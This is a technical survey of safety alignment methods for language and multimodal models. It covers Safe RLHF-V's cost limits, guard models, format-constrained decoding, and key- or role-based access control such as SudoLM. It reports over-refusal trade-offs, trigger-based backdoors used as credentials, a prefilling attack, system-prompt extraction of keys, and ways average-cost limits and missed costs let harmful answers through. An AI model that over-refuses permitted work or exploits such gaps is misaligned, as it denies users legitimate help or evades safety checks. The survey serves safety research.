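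Ji and colleagues argue that images matter more in their data than in older datasets. Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe responses to 3.6% of the prompts without the images and 27.6% with them. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, had a model rate the requests instead of the responses, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 or less is unsafe. The requests averaged 1.96 as text alone and 2.17 with the images. On average, they were therefore unsafe even without the images. The two results are compatible, since an image may make a model more willing to answer a request that was already harmful. But a model could learn to refuse most of these requests from their wording alone.

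### The limit and its multiplier

The cost model learns from the safety labels. Its loss includes a term that pushes safe responses below zero and harmful ones above it. With R for the reward model's score, C for the cost model's score and E for an average over prompts and answers, the problem is

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where d is the limit, often zero. The Lagrangian combines the two parts into one quantity:

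L = E[R] − λ × (E[C] − d)

Training changes the model's weights to raise L, and changes the multiplier λ, which can't be negative, to lower it. After each step, with α for the step size,

λ ← λ + α × (E[C] − d)

So λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. Training aims to increase the score R − λC. In a hypothetical case, the antibiotic dose has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2, and the advice to call a pharmacist has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. The table starts from λ = 0.5, with d = 0 and α = 0.5.

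| Step | Average cost of all answers | New λ | Score of the dose | Score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.50 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.55 | 1.90 | 3.55 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 1.35 | 2.30 | 3.35 |
| 4 | −0.8 | 0.95 | 3.10 | 2.95 |

After step 4 the dose scores higher again, so harmful answers may become more common and push λ back up.

### Keeping the training stable

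Ji and colleagues found that plain updates of λ could make a multimodal model collapse. They took several steps to prevent this:

- They capped λ, which they call a budget bound.
- They divided the combined objective by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier doesn't produce huge changes to the weights.
- They estimated the average cost over many recent answers.
- They penalised drift from the reference model in both the reward and the cost.
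- They kept training on ordinary instructions, to preserve the model's other abilities.

The cap on λ can be too low. In the table, the answer that gives the dose scores higher whenever λ is below 1, so with a cap of 0.8 training would never favour the safer answer, and the cost could stay above the limit. The cap seems to have been high enough in the training run that Ji and colleagues published, where λ quickly reached its cap, oscillated as the cost neared the limit, and finally fell to zero.

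Safe RLHF-V also tests keeping λ fixed. The results then depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values led to gibberish. When λ was updated during training, the model beat its starting version about 70% of the time on both helpfulness and safety, whatever the initial λ.

### A guard outside the model

Beaver-Guard-V, a separate model that checks prompts and responses, was trained on the same labels. When it rejects a response, the main model writes another. Ji and colleagues report that five rounds of checking and regenerating responses improved the safety of untreated models by an average of 40.9%.

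On the paper's test data, the guard caught 87% of harmful cases but wrongly flagged 20% of safe ones, and would block those safe responses at least on the first attempt. A version without severity levels caught 93% but wrongly flagged 47%, a rate the paper describes as low. Llama Guard 3 Vision, an existing guard model, caught 84% and wrongly flagged 71%.

### What the 34% figures measure

Ji and colleagues claim that Safe RLHF-V improves safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%. They trained three models and had GPT-4o compare each model's answers from before and after this training on five safety benchmarks: BeaverTails-V, MM-SafetyBench, SPA-VL, VLGuard and VLSBench. A model that hadn't changed would win 50% of the comparisons. The table shows the win rates averaged over the five benchmarks.

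| Base model | Safety win rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.6 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.7 | 72.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.7 | 67.1 |

The claimed helpfulness gain fits LLaVA-1.6-7B, since 67.1 is 34.3% more than 50. The same calculation for safety gives 33.4%, not 34.2%.

The instructions for the judge, GPT-4o, set the safety score for a bare refusal at 0, on a scale from −3 to 3, and reserve the top scores for answers with detailed reasons and warnings. In one published example, the untrained model refused to explain how to manipulate colleagues, while the trained model discussed ethics and good communication instead. GPT-4o rated the trained model's answer as safer. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from better explanations, so neither figure means that the model gave a third fewer harmful answers.

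Models trained on safety labels alone can score higher on safety than models trained with Safe RLHF-V. On BeaverTails-V, LLaVA-1.5-7B won 95.7% of the safety comparisons after reinforcement learning from safety labels alone, but only 57.9% after Safe RLHF-V. Safe RLHF-V's advantage is that it improved both helpfulness and safety in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

### Refusals and later safety training

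Ji and colleagues don't report over-refusal, the rate at which their models refuse harmless requests. Wu and colleagues found that safety training on preference pairs can increase it. After training on 1,000 of their examples, Qwen2-VL-7B gave safe answers to 87.9% of harmful requests and refused 4.1% of harmless ones. With 20,000 examples, the figures were 95.9% and 8.9%. With all 53,101, safe answers rose to 96.9% and over-refusal fell to 6.3%.

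Their dataset includes 10,115 pairs with the same text but different images, one making the request safe and the other making it unsafe. For example, a question about which attachments to use to "shoot" a crowd from a distance would be harmless with a photograph of camera lenses but not with one of a rifle. Training uses a term like mDPO's conditional term, but with the edited image in place of a crop. Training the same model on Safe RLHF-V's preference data gave a lower safety score, 93.7%, but the comparison used DPO without a cost limit, and both versions started from a model already trained on Wu and colleagues' data.

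A safety score can also rise because answers become less useful. Zou and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a model with 2 billion parameters and tested it on SIUO, a benchmark of requests that look harmless but can lead to unsafe answers. The share of safe answers rose from 43.1% to 72.5%, but the share of effective answers fell from 49.7% to 23.4%. The share that were both safe and effective fell from 9.6% to 3.6%. For a model with 4 billion parameters, that share rose from 40.7% to 43.1%.

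Developers of large models see the same trade-off. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning tended to make the model better at refusing harmful requests but worse at complying with harmless ones, even though the training covered both. A later stage of training reversed the pattern. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) describes the opposite problem. Models trained on two objectives still tended to answer requests they had recognised as harmful, so the researchers taught them to refuse before starting reinforcement learning.

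*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) changes how training combines two scores when one matters more. Suppose an answer scores 1 point below average on safety and 3 above average on helpfulness. Adding these gives +2, so training would encourage the answer. The new rule lets helpfulness shrink the safety signal but never reverse it. With equal weights, the result is −1 × (1 − tanh 3), or about −0.005, so training discourages the answer only very slightly.

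### What an average allows

Safe RLHF-V limits the average cost of answers. If 990 answers have a cost of −1 and 10 have a cost of +10, the average is (−990 + 100)/1,000 = −0.89. This meets a limit of zero, although ten answers are harmful. With these costs, up to 90 answers in 1,000 could be harmful without the average exceeding zero.

Ji and colleagues first define the safety limit for every answer, but their training procedure applies it only to the average across answers. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that many methods relax a limit on every possible response because it is hard to train for. An average limit can leave room for much worse cases. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tested control systems on three simulated navigation tasks and found that the worst 10% of runs averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the allowed limit.

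Some methods instead limit the average cost of the worst cases, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version for language models. In the example, limiting the average cost of the worst 10% of answers to zero would reduce the permitted number of harmful answers from 90 to 9. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the full distribution of costs with that of the reference model.

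All these calculations use costs from a learned model. Ji and colleagues' cost model, trained on 30,000 pairs, gave 89.7% of responses a cost with the correct sign. If it mistakenly gave the ten harmful answers a cost of −1, the measured average would improve to −1. Training could make such errors more common, because it doesn't penalize harmful answers that the cost model misses.

### Certifiable Safe RLHF

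Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, criticise both the changing multiplier and the cost model in the original Safe RLHF. Working only with text, they replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty:

maximise E[R] − λ × max(E[C] − d, 0)

The penalty is zero as long as the average cost is within the limit d. The theorem in Safe RLHF-V assumes that every reward is between −R_max and R_max. If λ is at least R_max/ε, the best model under this objective has an average cost of at most d + ε and is at least as helpful as the best model that stays within the limit. With R_max at 10 and ε at 0.1, λ would have to be at least 100.

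The proof also assumes that the best model within the limit has an average reward of at least zero, though doubling λ would make this assumption unnecessary. The theorem describes the best possible model, which training may not find. Pandit and colleagues chose λ by experiment instead of calculating it from R_max. At λ = 30, every answer they tested scored as safe, but many became much less helpful.

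This certificate doesn't solve the problem with averages. The example with ten harmful answers would still incur no penalty, and Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective works "in expectation (not per-sample)". Their costs run from 0 to 1, and they count answers below 0.5 as safe. If 0.5 were also the training limit, half the answers could score 0.95 and half 0.05 without any penalty.

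The certificate can't correct errors in the cost model either, but Pandit and colleagues built a better cost model, trained on "safe" or "unsafe" labels instead of comparisons. They argue that comparisons can give a safe answer a positive cost just because another answer is safer. Their worked example is doubtful, because it counts each safety label once per answer, while the loss they criticise counts it in every pair. When the labels are counted in every pair, with equal weights, the safe answer in the example has a cost of −0.45, so it is still classed as safe.

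The experimental evidence is stronger. On 1,000 test responses, the Safe RLHF cost model wrongly flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe, while the Safe RLHF-V cost model, trained on the same data, wrongly flagged 22. The Safe RLHF-V model missed 8 of the 534 unsafe responses, and the older model missed none.

Human reviewers then judged models trained with each combination of cost model and objective. The table shows the percentage of answers they considered safe.

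| Cost model | Changing multiplier | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | 75.3 | 93.6 |

The new cost model alone helped more than the fixed penalty alone, and using both helped most. These prompts came from the researchers' own dataset. The difference between the new method and Safe RLHF was smaller on XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming keywords. Reviewers judged that the new method handled 225 correctly, compared with 221 for Safe RLHF, so both failed on about one in ten.

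Pandit and colleagues also offer a guarantee for individual answers. The model writes several candidates, and the system applies the penalty to each one's own cost and picks the one with the highest score. If at least one candidate has a cost within the limit and a reward of at least zero, a large enough λ ensures that the chosen answer's cost is at most d + ε.

This answers the objection about averages only when the model has produced a suitable candidate, and it still depends on the learned cost. With ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen answers safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF. To cover prompts with no safe candidate, the system would need a rule for when to refuse.

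## Rules a program can check: format, length and content

Safe RLHF-V has to learn from labels what counts as harm, and it limits harm only on average. But a program can check some rules without error, such as a word limit or a requirement that every item come from a fixed list. Developers can use such a program to train the model, or they can restrict the tokens the model may choose so that it can't break the rule.

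### Training on a verifier's scores

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *From Instructions to Constraints*, propose a training method called ACT (Aligning to Constraints). Somebody has to write a checking program, but nobody has to label the answers:

1. Choose a rule that the task implies, and write a verifier for it.
2. Have the model write several different answers to each prompt. The most useful bad answers are ones the model is likely to give, since penalising an answer it would hardly ever give changes little.
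3. Run the verifier, which gives each answer a score called the constraint satisfaction rate.
4. Train the model to produce the highest-scoring answer, and to make higher-scoring answers more probable than lower-scoring ones.

For each pair of answers, the ranking part of the loss is

max(0, P(lower-scoring answer) − P(higher-scoring answer))

One of the test tasks is to label a name in a sentence with one or more of 112 types. Any narrow type must come with its broader type, so "artist" also needs "person". Suppose the model gives "artist" alone a probability of 0.30 and "person, artist" a probability of 0.20. The ranking loss is the difference, 0.10, and it reaches zero as soon as the two are equally probable, when the model would still break the rule as often as it followed it. Any further improvement has to come from the other part of the training, which keeps raising the probability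 of the best answer.

All the experiments used Falcon-7B-Instruct, a small text model. In the labelling task, ACT with 1,000 unlabelled sentences came close to the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences with human labels. Putting the rules in the prompt made the original model follow them more often but didn't make it more accurate.

A verifier can also compare an answer with its prompt. For news summaries, ACT used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are, to compare each summary with its article. Human judges found 54% of the original model's summaries consistent with the article. ACT raised this to 68%, as did fine-tuning on 1,000 human-written summaries. The human-written summaries scored 81%. A summary with one wrong number could still get a high BERTScore.

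The third kind of verifier compares answers to related questions. If one question asks what happened before an event and another asks what happened after it, no event should appear in both answers. ACT added 2.4 or 5.5 points to the score of a model already trained on some labelled examples, depending on how the score averages the questions. Training on more labelled examples worked better. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the answers are correct, since two empty answers would also pass.

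A model can apply a rule it learned on some tasks to a new one. Wang, Shang and colleagues trained Falcon on two tasks to copy its answers word for word from the input, then tested it on a third. It followed the rule in 76.2% of cases, up from 58.8%. The gain is useful, but software that needs an exact quotation would still fail on nearly a quarter of the answers.

### Rules for answers about images

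*MM-IFEngine* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generates training data for multimodal models. It picks detailed images, has GPT-4o write a suitable task for each one, and adds rules from a list of 32 kinds, such as a word limit or a required opening phrase. Another model removes rules that contradict each other or the task.

A large open model, InternVL2.5-78B, then answered the prompts. It couldn't follow every rule, so the researchers set the pass mark at 80%. Some of the 23,000 "good" answers may therefore break a rule. For DPO, they paired each good answer with a rejected one from Qwen2-VL-7B, which received the same image and task without the rules. Because the rejected answers come from a much smaller model, DPO may also teach differences in quality unrelated to the rules.

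The MM-IFEval benchmark has 300 questions with rules about the output and 100 that depend on perception. An output question might ask for a musician's thoughts in no more than 60 words. A perception question asks which letters on a poster remain visible when its right half is covered, listed in order and separated by commas. A program checks word counts and similar rules, and a language model judges the rest. To judge tone, the model compares the answer with one written without the tone rule.

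The table gives scores in per cent. IFEval is a text-only benchmark of instruction following.

| Model | Output rules | Perception | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.7 | 40.0 | 47.4 |
| with supervised training | 57.0 | 38.0 | 52.6 |
| with DPO | 55.2 | 43.0 | 59.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | 45.9 | 21.0 | 50.7 |
| with supervised training | 59.3 | 19.0 | 56.3 |
| with DPO | 58.7 | 21.0 | 69.1 |

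Supervised training and DPO both improved the models' control over their output by 12 to 14 points. Perception hardly changed, unsurprisingly, because practice with word limits doesn't help a model read a poster. The two methods scored almost the same on MM-IFEval as a whole. Ding and colleagues say that DPO was significantly better, but its advantage came mostly from the text-only test.

GPT-4o led MM-IFEval with 64.6%, followed by GPT-4o mini with 62.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 61.7%. The best open model without the extra training, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 50.8%. On the perception questions, no model scored above 44%.

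### Following the rule and getting the answer right

A single score can hide whether a model broke a rule or misread the picture. *MMIFEvol* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted three giraffes in a picture of seven and got full marks for following the instruction but zero for accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, one task | Rules, one task | Accuracy, several tasks | Rules, several tasks |
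|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.5 | 86.7 | 76.0 | 84.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 71.9 | 80.4 | 67.7 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5 | 82.8 | 58.7 | 63.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 58.5 | 63.6 | 58.9 | 61.8 |

Gemini scored lowest on length, averaging about 65 for word limits and at least 89 for each of the other four kinds of rule, including tone. Word limits are among the easiest rules for a program to check, so a developer could count the words in each answer and ask for another if it breaks the limit.

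Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 52,000 instructions like those in the benchmark raised its score for following rules on single tasks from 67.1 to 95.8. But the paper also gives the untrained model's score as 82.8, which would make the gain 13.0 points rather than 28.7. On MM-IFEval, the same training added only 3.1 points.

Developers have since replaced all the models tested on these two benchmarks with newer ones, so the scores are better evidence of which instructions are difficult than of how well today's leading models follow them.

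### Blocking tokens that would break the format

Training makes violations rarer, while constrained decoding can make some of them impossible. For this, the developer writes a grammar, a formal description of every permitted output. JSON, which stores data as named fields, is a common output format because other software can read it.

Before the model chooses each token, a parser works out which tokens could still lead to a complete, permitted output. The system sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose a record's unit must be "mg" or "ml", and the model gives "mg" a probability of 0.5, "milligrams" 0.3 and "ml" 0.2. With "milligrams" blocked, "mg" rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and "ml" to about 0.29.

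At the start, every permitted output is still possible. Each new token leaves at least one permitted way to finish, and the model can stop only when the output is complete. This guarantees that any output that finishes has the right form, whatever the model's weights or the prompt. But an output cut off by the length limit can still be invalid.

### How masking changes the model's choices

The parser checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach it. Suppose the model picks A as the first token with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Without a mask, its output turns out valid 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B.

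| First token | Probability | Chance of a valid output | Both | Correct share | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 14% | 60% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 86% | 40% |

Letting the model write freely and discarding invalid outputs would give the correct shares. Out of 100 attempts, 6 valid outputs would start with A and 36 with B, so A's share would be 6/42, or 14%. Masking keeps A at 60% because A can lead to a valid output, even though it seldom does. When the model starts with A, it then has to finish an output it would rarely have written.

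*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) traces the error to how masking rescales probabilities. At each step, masking divides the probability of each valid token by the total probability of all valid tokens. If the model can only go wrong at the second token, masking divides the probabilities of valid outputs that start with A by 0.1 and of those that start with B by 0.9. This turns 0.06 into 0.6 and 0.36 into 0.4.

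Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, show the effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without masking, it gets this right about 90% of the time. They then used masking with a grammar that allowed 00000 and any string of five digits that starts with 1, and only 30% of the strings ended in 1. About half the time the model started with 0, after which the grammar allowed only 00000.

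Their proposed repair, grammar-aligned decoding, multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model would go on to produce a valid output, which is the calculation in the table. Working out that chance for a real model would mean considering every possible continuation, so their algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from earlier samples. The first sample uses ordinary masking. If it starts with A, the algorithm finds that only a tenth of the probability after A is valid. For the next sample, A's share falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.40), or 13%. Once a sample has also started with B, A's share settles at 14%.

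Real grammars have far more branches, and on some problems ASAp was still far from the right probabilities after 2,000 samples. On one programming problem, it produced 1,588 correct answers out of 2,000, compared with 12 for masking. On another, ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363. A system that generates one record per request would gain nothing from ASAp, because ASAp draws its first sample the same way masking does.

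Later methods try to reduce the computation needed. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2025) does this by accepting some distortion. *TreeCoder* (2025) describes two alternatives to ASAp, one that develops several partial outputs at once and another that repeatedly edits a finished output.

### Whether format rules lower accuracy

The distortion explains only a small part of the accuracy that models lose when they must use a format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking. It tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles in four formats, including JSON.

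| Condition | Valid format (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | – | 61.5 |
| Format requested in the prompt | 55.7 | 57.3 |
| Format requested, with masking | 92.2 | 55.7 |

Most of the accuracy loss came from asking for a format. Models usually wrote less when they had to use one, and the answers whose length changed most were the most likely to become wrong. Having the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in only 2, but this requires a second call to the model.

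Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. But masking for XML, another data format, cut GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with phrases about solving the problem instead of a solution. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered JSON and didn't carry over to XML.

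Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, got a very different result. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to answer in JSON, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. Lee and colleagues used a relatively simple JSON schema (a list of the fields that a record must have and what each may contain). Fan's instructions ran to 1,774 characters and asked for the known values, the approach and a check of each step, and many of Haiku's answers reached the length limit before they were complete. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with a limit four times as high, so the limit doesn't fully explain the drop.

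Fan concludes that requiring a format does harm when a problem is already close to the limit of what a model can solve. Even Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven fewer of 133 competition mathematics problems with a required format, though that difference is small. Fan also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which fits the small effects on easy problems.

Forcing GPT-4o mini to reply with a function call (a tool request) caused the largest loss, cutting its accuracy from 60% to 10%. The model wrote only the values for the function, without writing out any reasoning. A hospital that wants a structured order should let the model work out its answer first.

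Format rules can also help. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that constraints suited to the target program help small models more than large ones.

### A valid record with the wrong dose

In a hypothetical example, a doctor photographs a medication chart and asks a model to turn it into a prescription record. Masking ensures that the record follows the schema.

| Field | What the schema allows | Chart | Record |
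|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Any text | Warfarin | Warfarin |
| Dose | A positive number | 2.5 | 25 |
| Unit | mg, µg or ml | mg | mg |
| Times a day | A whole number from 1 to 4 | 1 | 1 |

The model missed the decimal point, but the record passes every check. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this kind of failure "wrong answer, valid schema". The valid format may make the error harder to notice, because nothing in the format would cause the receiving software to reject the record.

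The developer could add an upper limit of 10 mg for this drug. If masking enforced the limit, the model could write "2" but not "5" after it, and might finish with a dose of 2 mg. That dose is also wrong, but it looks plausible. It would be safer to let the model write 25, reject the record afterwards and show the doctor why. Even then, a misreading of 2.5 as 5 would pass the check.

### What a program can and can't check

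The example involves three kinds of rule, which differ in what a program needs to check them.

| What the check needs | Examples | How it can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer and the prompt | At most 60 words; valid JSON; a type from the list; words copied from the input | The answer follows the rule but is false |
| Outside data | Dose suits the patient's weight; no recorded allergy; drug is in stock | The data are wrong, missing or out of date |
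| Judgement | Record matches the photograph; summary is faithful; explanation is clear to a parent | The judge makes a mistake |

Masking suits many, but not all, of the rules in the first row. A mask could stop an answer at 60 words, but this might cut off a warning partway through. Counting the words afterwards and asking for a shorter version would work better.

The rules in the second row are usually simple to program, but it is harder to supply the check with accurate, current data. A dose check that uses a child's weight from last year can approve the wrong amount even if the code is correct. Checking whether the user is allowed to make the request also requires outside data.

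Rules in the third row need a person or another model to check them. Ding and colleagues compared their scoring of 162 rules with human judgement and found 91% agreement. That may be good enough for ranking models, but not for approving prescriptions. In the warfarin case, a second model could read the dose from the chart independently, and the software could flag any difference. If both models missed the same faint decimal point, the record would still pass, so a person should compare the dose with the chart before anyone gives the drug.

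Some instructions belong in more than one row. A program can check "Don't name a prescription drug" against a list of drug names, but it would miss "the blood thinner your father takes". A developer can enforce the list with a program and train the model on the broader rule, but passing the program's check doesn't prove that an answer complies.

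## SudoLM and permissioned models: who may be told what

Whether a model should name a drug or a dose can depend on who is asking, but ordinary safety training teaches a model to give everyone the same refusal. If a doctor and a patient's relative both ask for the maximum dose of a prescription drug, the model may tell both to consult a healthcare professional, even though the doctor is one.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SudoLM*, want a single model that gives the doctor the dose but refuses to give it to the relative. They considered two simpler designs. Developers could train separate models for professionals and the public, but they would have to maintain every version. They could also filter an unrestricted model's output. Liu and colleagues object that such a model would mix restricted and public information in its answers, so the filter would block many answers to questions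 that could have been answered with public knowledge alone.

### A key in the prompt

SudoLM checks for a secret key, a string of ten random tokens that authorised users put in the system prompt. The key has to go there because, when the researchers put it in the user's message, a model treated it as a mixture of languages and tried to translate it.

The training method is DPO, with these preference pairs:

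| Question | Key | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Present | Detailed answer | Refusal |
| Restricted | Absent | Refusal | Detailed answer |
| Public | Not needed | Detailed answer | Refusal |

Each restricted question has opposite labels with and without the key, so a model that ignores the key can't get both pairs right. The mirrored image pairs described earlier work the same way, with the image in place of the key. The loss formula printed in the paper leaves out restricted questions asked without the key, probably by mistake, since the trained models did learn to refuse them.

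Security researchers call this kind of hidden trigger a backdoor. Attackers usually plant backdoors to make a model misbehave, but here the trigger unlocks knowledge for authorised users.

### How well the key worked

The experiments used three Llama models and two kinds of restricted knowledge. In the medical setting, every medical question was restricted. The data came from about 7,320 patient-doctor exchanges on an online forum, with a fifth held out for testing.

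The other setting restricted particular facts. It used TOFU, a dataset with 20 questions on each of 200 invented authors. The models could not already contain facts about these people, so Liu and colleagues first trained them to memorise facts about all 200. They then restricted the 400 questions about 20 of the authors and left the other 3,600 public.

The medical models refused nothing they should have answered, and without the key they answered fewer than 1% of the restricted questions. On TOFU, accuracy was between 94.8% and 98.1%. That sounds nearly as good, but a model that answered everything would score 90.9%, because only 400 of the 4,400 test prompts call for a refusal. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

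| Model | Restricted questions answered without the key, out of 400 | Wrong refusals, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69 | 103 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5 | 77 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43 | 188 |

Llama 2 7B therefore answered about 17% of the questions it should have refused, though some of those answers may have been wrong.

Liu and colleagues also tried 30 random keys of 5, 10 or 20 tokens, and report that every model refused every restricted question. Oddly, the models refused more reliably with a wrong key than with no key, which they don't explain. The test is also easy to pass. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token keys, so nobody will find the right one by chance. A harder test would use keys with nine of the ten tokens correct, or have users try to argue the model out of refusing.

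SudoLM training did little harm to general ability. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Llama 3 8B scored 65.2% before training, 63.9% after the medical version of SudoLM, and 64.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on the medical data. With the key, the SudoLM model answered medical questions about as well as the ordinary fine-tuned model.

However, it scored 63.9% on MMLU without the key. MMLU includes medical subjects, so a model that refused all medical questions should have scored lower. Perhaps it didn't refuse exam questions, or perhaps the scoring only compared the answer options and so couldn't detect a refusal.

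### A credential that anyone can copy

The key is ordinary text, so a doctor could paste it into a message to a colleague. Liu and colleagues warn that a leaked key would expose the restricted knowledge and recommend strict key management. But all authorised users share one key, so a hospital couldn't tell who had leaked it. Training also fixes the key in the weights, so replacing it requires retraining the model.

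The hospital's server could add the key after a doctor logs in, so staff never see it. This would prevent casual sharing, though a user might still get the model to repeat its system prompt.

Keeping the key secret doesn't make the refusals reliable either. Llama 2 7B gave the 69 answers without a key. The restricted knowledge is still in the weights, and SudoLM has only learned a tendency to withhold it.

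### sudoLLM: marking the role in the wording

Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *sudoLLM*, separate the credential from the text that the user types. The user logs in normally, and the system then rewrites every question in a way that tells the model the user's role:

1. Leave the 500 most common words available to everyone, and randomly divide the tokens for rarer words into two halves, one for experts and one for laypeople.
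2. Have a small language model rephrase each question. Before it picks each token, subtract 10 from the score of any token in the other role's half.
3. Train the main model to answer questions with the expert wording and to refuse restricted questions with the lay wording.

Subtracting 10 from a token's score divides its relative probability by about 22,000. Suppose the small model would choose "necessary" with probability 0.6 and "essential" with probability 0.4, but "necessary" belongs to the lay half. In an expert's question, the model will then choose "essential" more than 99.9% of the time. A single word is weak evidence of the role, but the pattern across a whole question can reveal it.

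A layperson can't gain access by imitating an expert's wording, because the system rewrites that question too, but a stolen password would still work. The hospital can withdraw access by closing an account, without retraining the model.

Saha and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini on medical and legal questions from online forums, along with general knowledge questions that anyone could ask. The table shows the percentage of restricted questions from a layperson that each model refused. None of the three types of test appeared in the training data.

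| Model and test | Instructions only | Ordinary fine-tuning | sudoLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MedQA (medical exams) | 69.6 | 1.0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU medical | 63.6 | 18.4 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, LegalBench | 46.8 | 36.8 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, MedQA | 0.2 | 0.0 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, MMLU medical | 25.4 | 0.6 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, LegalBench | 0.0 | 13.6 | 98.0 |

Models given ordinary fine-tuning, which leaves the wording of the question unchanged, refused every restricted question from the forums they had trained on, but hardly any medical exam questions. They seem to have learned to recognise forum posts rather than medicine. This casts doubt on SudoLM's medical results, because its training and test questions came from a single forum.

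The researchers also tried an attack that gives the model the start of a real answer and asks it to continue. With the first 25 words of the answer, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o 0.4% of the time with sudoLLM and 10.3% of the time with instructions alone. With the expert wording, it succeeded 93.3% of the time, so the model was clearly responding to the wording. Against GPT-4.1 mini, the attack still succeeded 43.5% of the time with sudoLLM.

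Saha and colleagues say that their models "fail closed", meaning that they refuse when in doubt. That describes GPT-4o but not GPT-4.1 mini, which answered over a third of the medical exam questions when laypeople asked them. Because it refuses when in doubt, GPT-4o with sudoLLM also refused experts on 5.4% of MedQA questions and 15.2% of LegalBench questions.

The rewriting could also change a question's meaning. OpenAI's o1 model correctly answered 89.2% of a sample of MMLU questions before rewriting and about 88.5% after. The average loss is small, but a hospital would need to check separately that the rewriting never replaces one drug name with another.

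### Permissioned LLMs: a separate component for each group

SudoLM and sudoLLM leave all the knowledge in one set of weights and train the model to withhold some of it. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, instead store each group's knowledge in a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train without changing the main model.

A security domain is a collection of records that require the same credentials. For a user u with access to the domains Sᵤ, a response is relevant if the system produced it using only the main model and the weights trained on Sᵤ. The system enforces access control correctly if every response to every user is relevant.

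There are three versions for users with access to several domains:

- Activate switches on all the permitted adapters and averages their effects.
- Merge combines the trained adapters into one in advance.
- Union trains a new adapter on the combined data.

The paper proves that all three enforce access control correctly. The proof is short because the definition concerns which weights the system uses, and the system selects them by the user's domains. It assumes that the login works and that nobody can alter a user's list of domains. Under those assumptions, forbidden adapters are switched off, so no prompt can extract what they learned, a guarantee that SudoLM can't offer.

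But the guarantee doesn't cover knowledge already in the main model, or confidential facts that someone has filed in the wrong domain. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that privileged knowledge is nearly impossible to separate from general abilities within a model's weights. Adapters avoid this difficulty only for new data.

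### Checking that the right component answered

An auditor also needs evidence that the software does what the proof assumes. Jayaraman and colleagues define access advantage for this. The auditor asks questions about the domains Sᵤ, first as a user with access to them and then as a user whose domains Sᵥ don't overlap with them:

average of [relevance score with Sᵤ − relevance score with Sᵥ] ≥ α

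The relevance score can be accuracy, and α is the smallest acceptable gap. If a user with access to laboratory records gets correct answers to 70% of questions about them, and a billing clerk without that access gets correct answers to 20%, the advantage is 0.5. When the score is accuracy, Jayaraman and colleagues consider any advantage above 0.2 sufficient.

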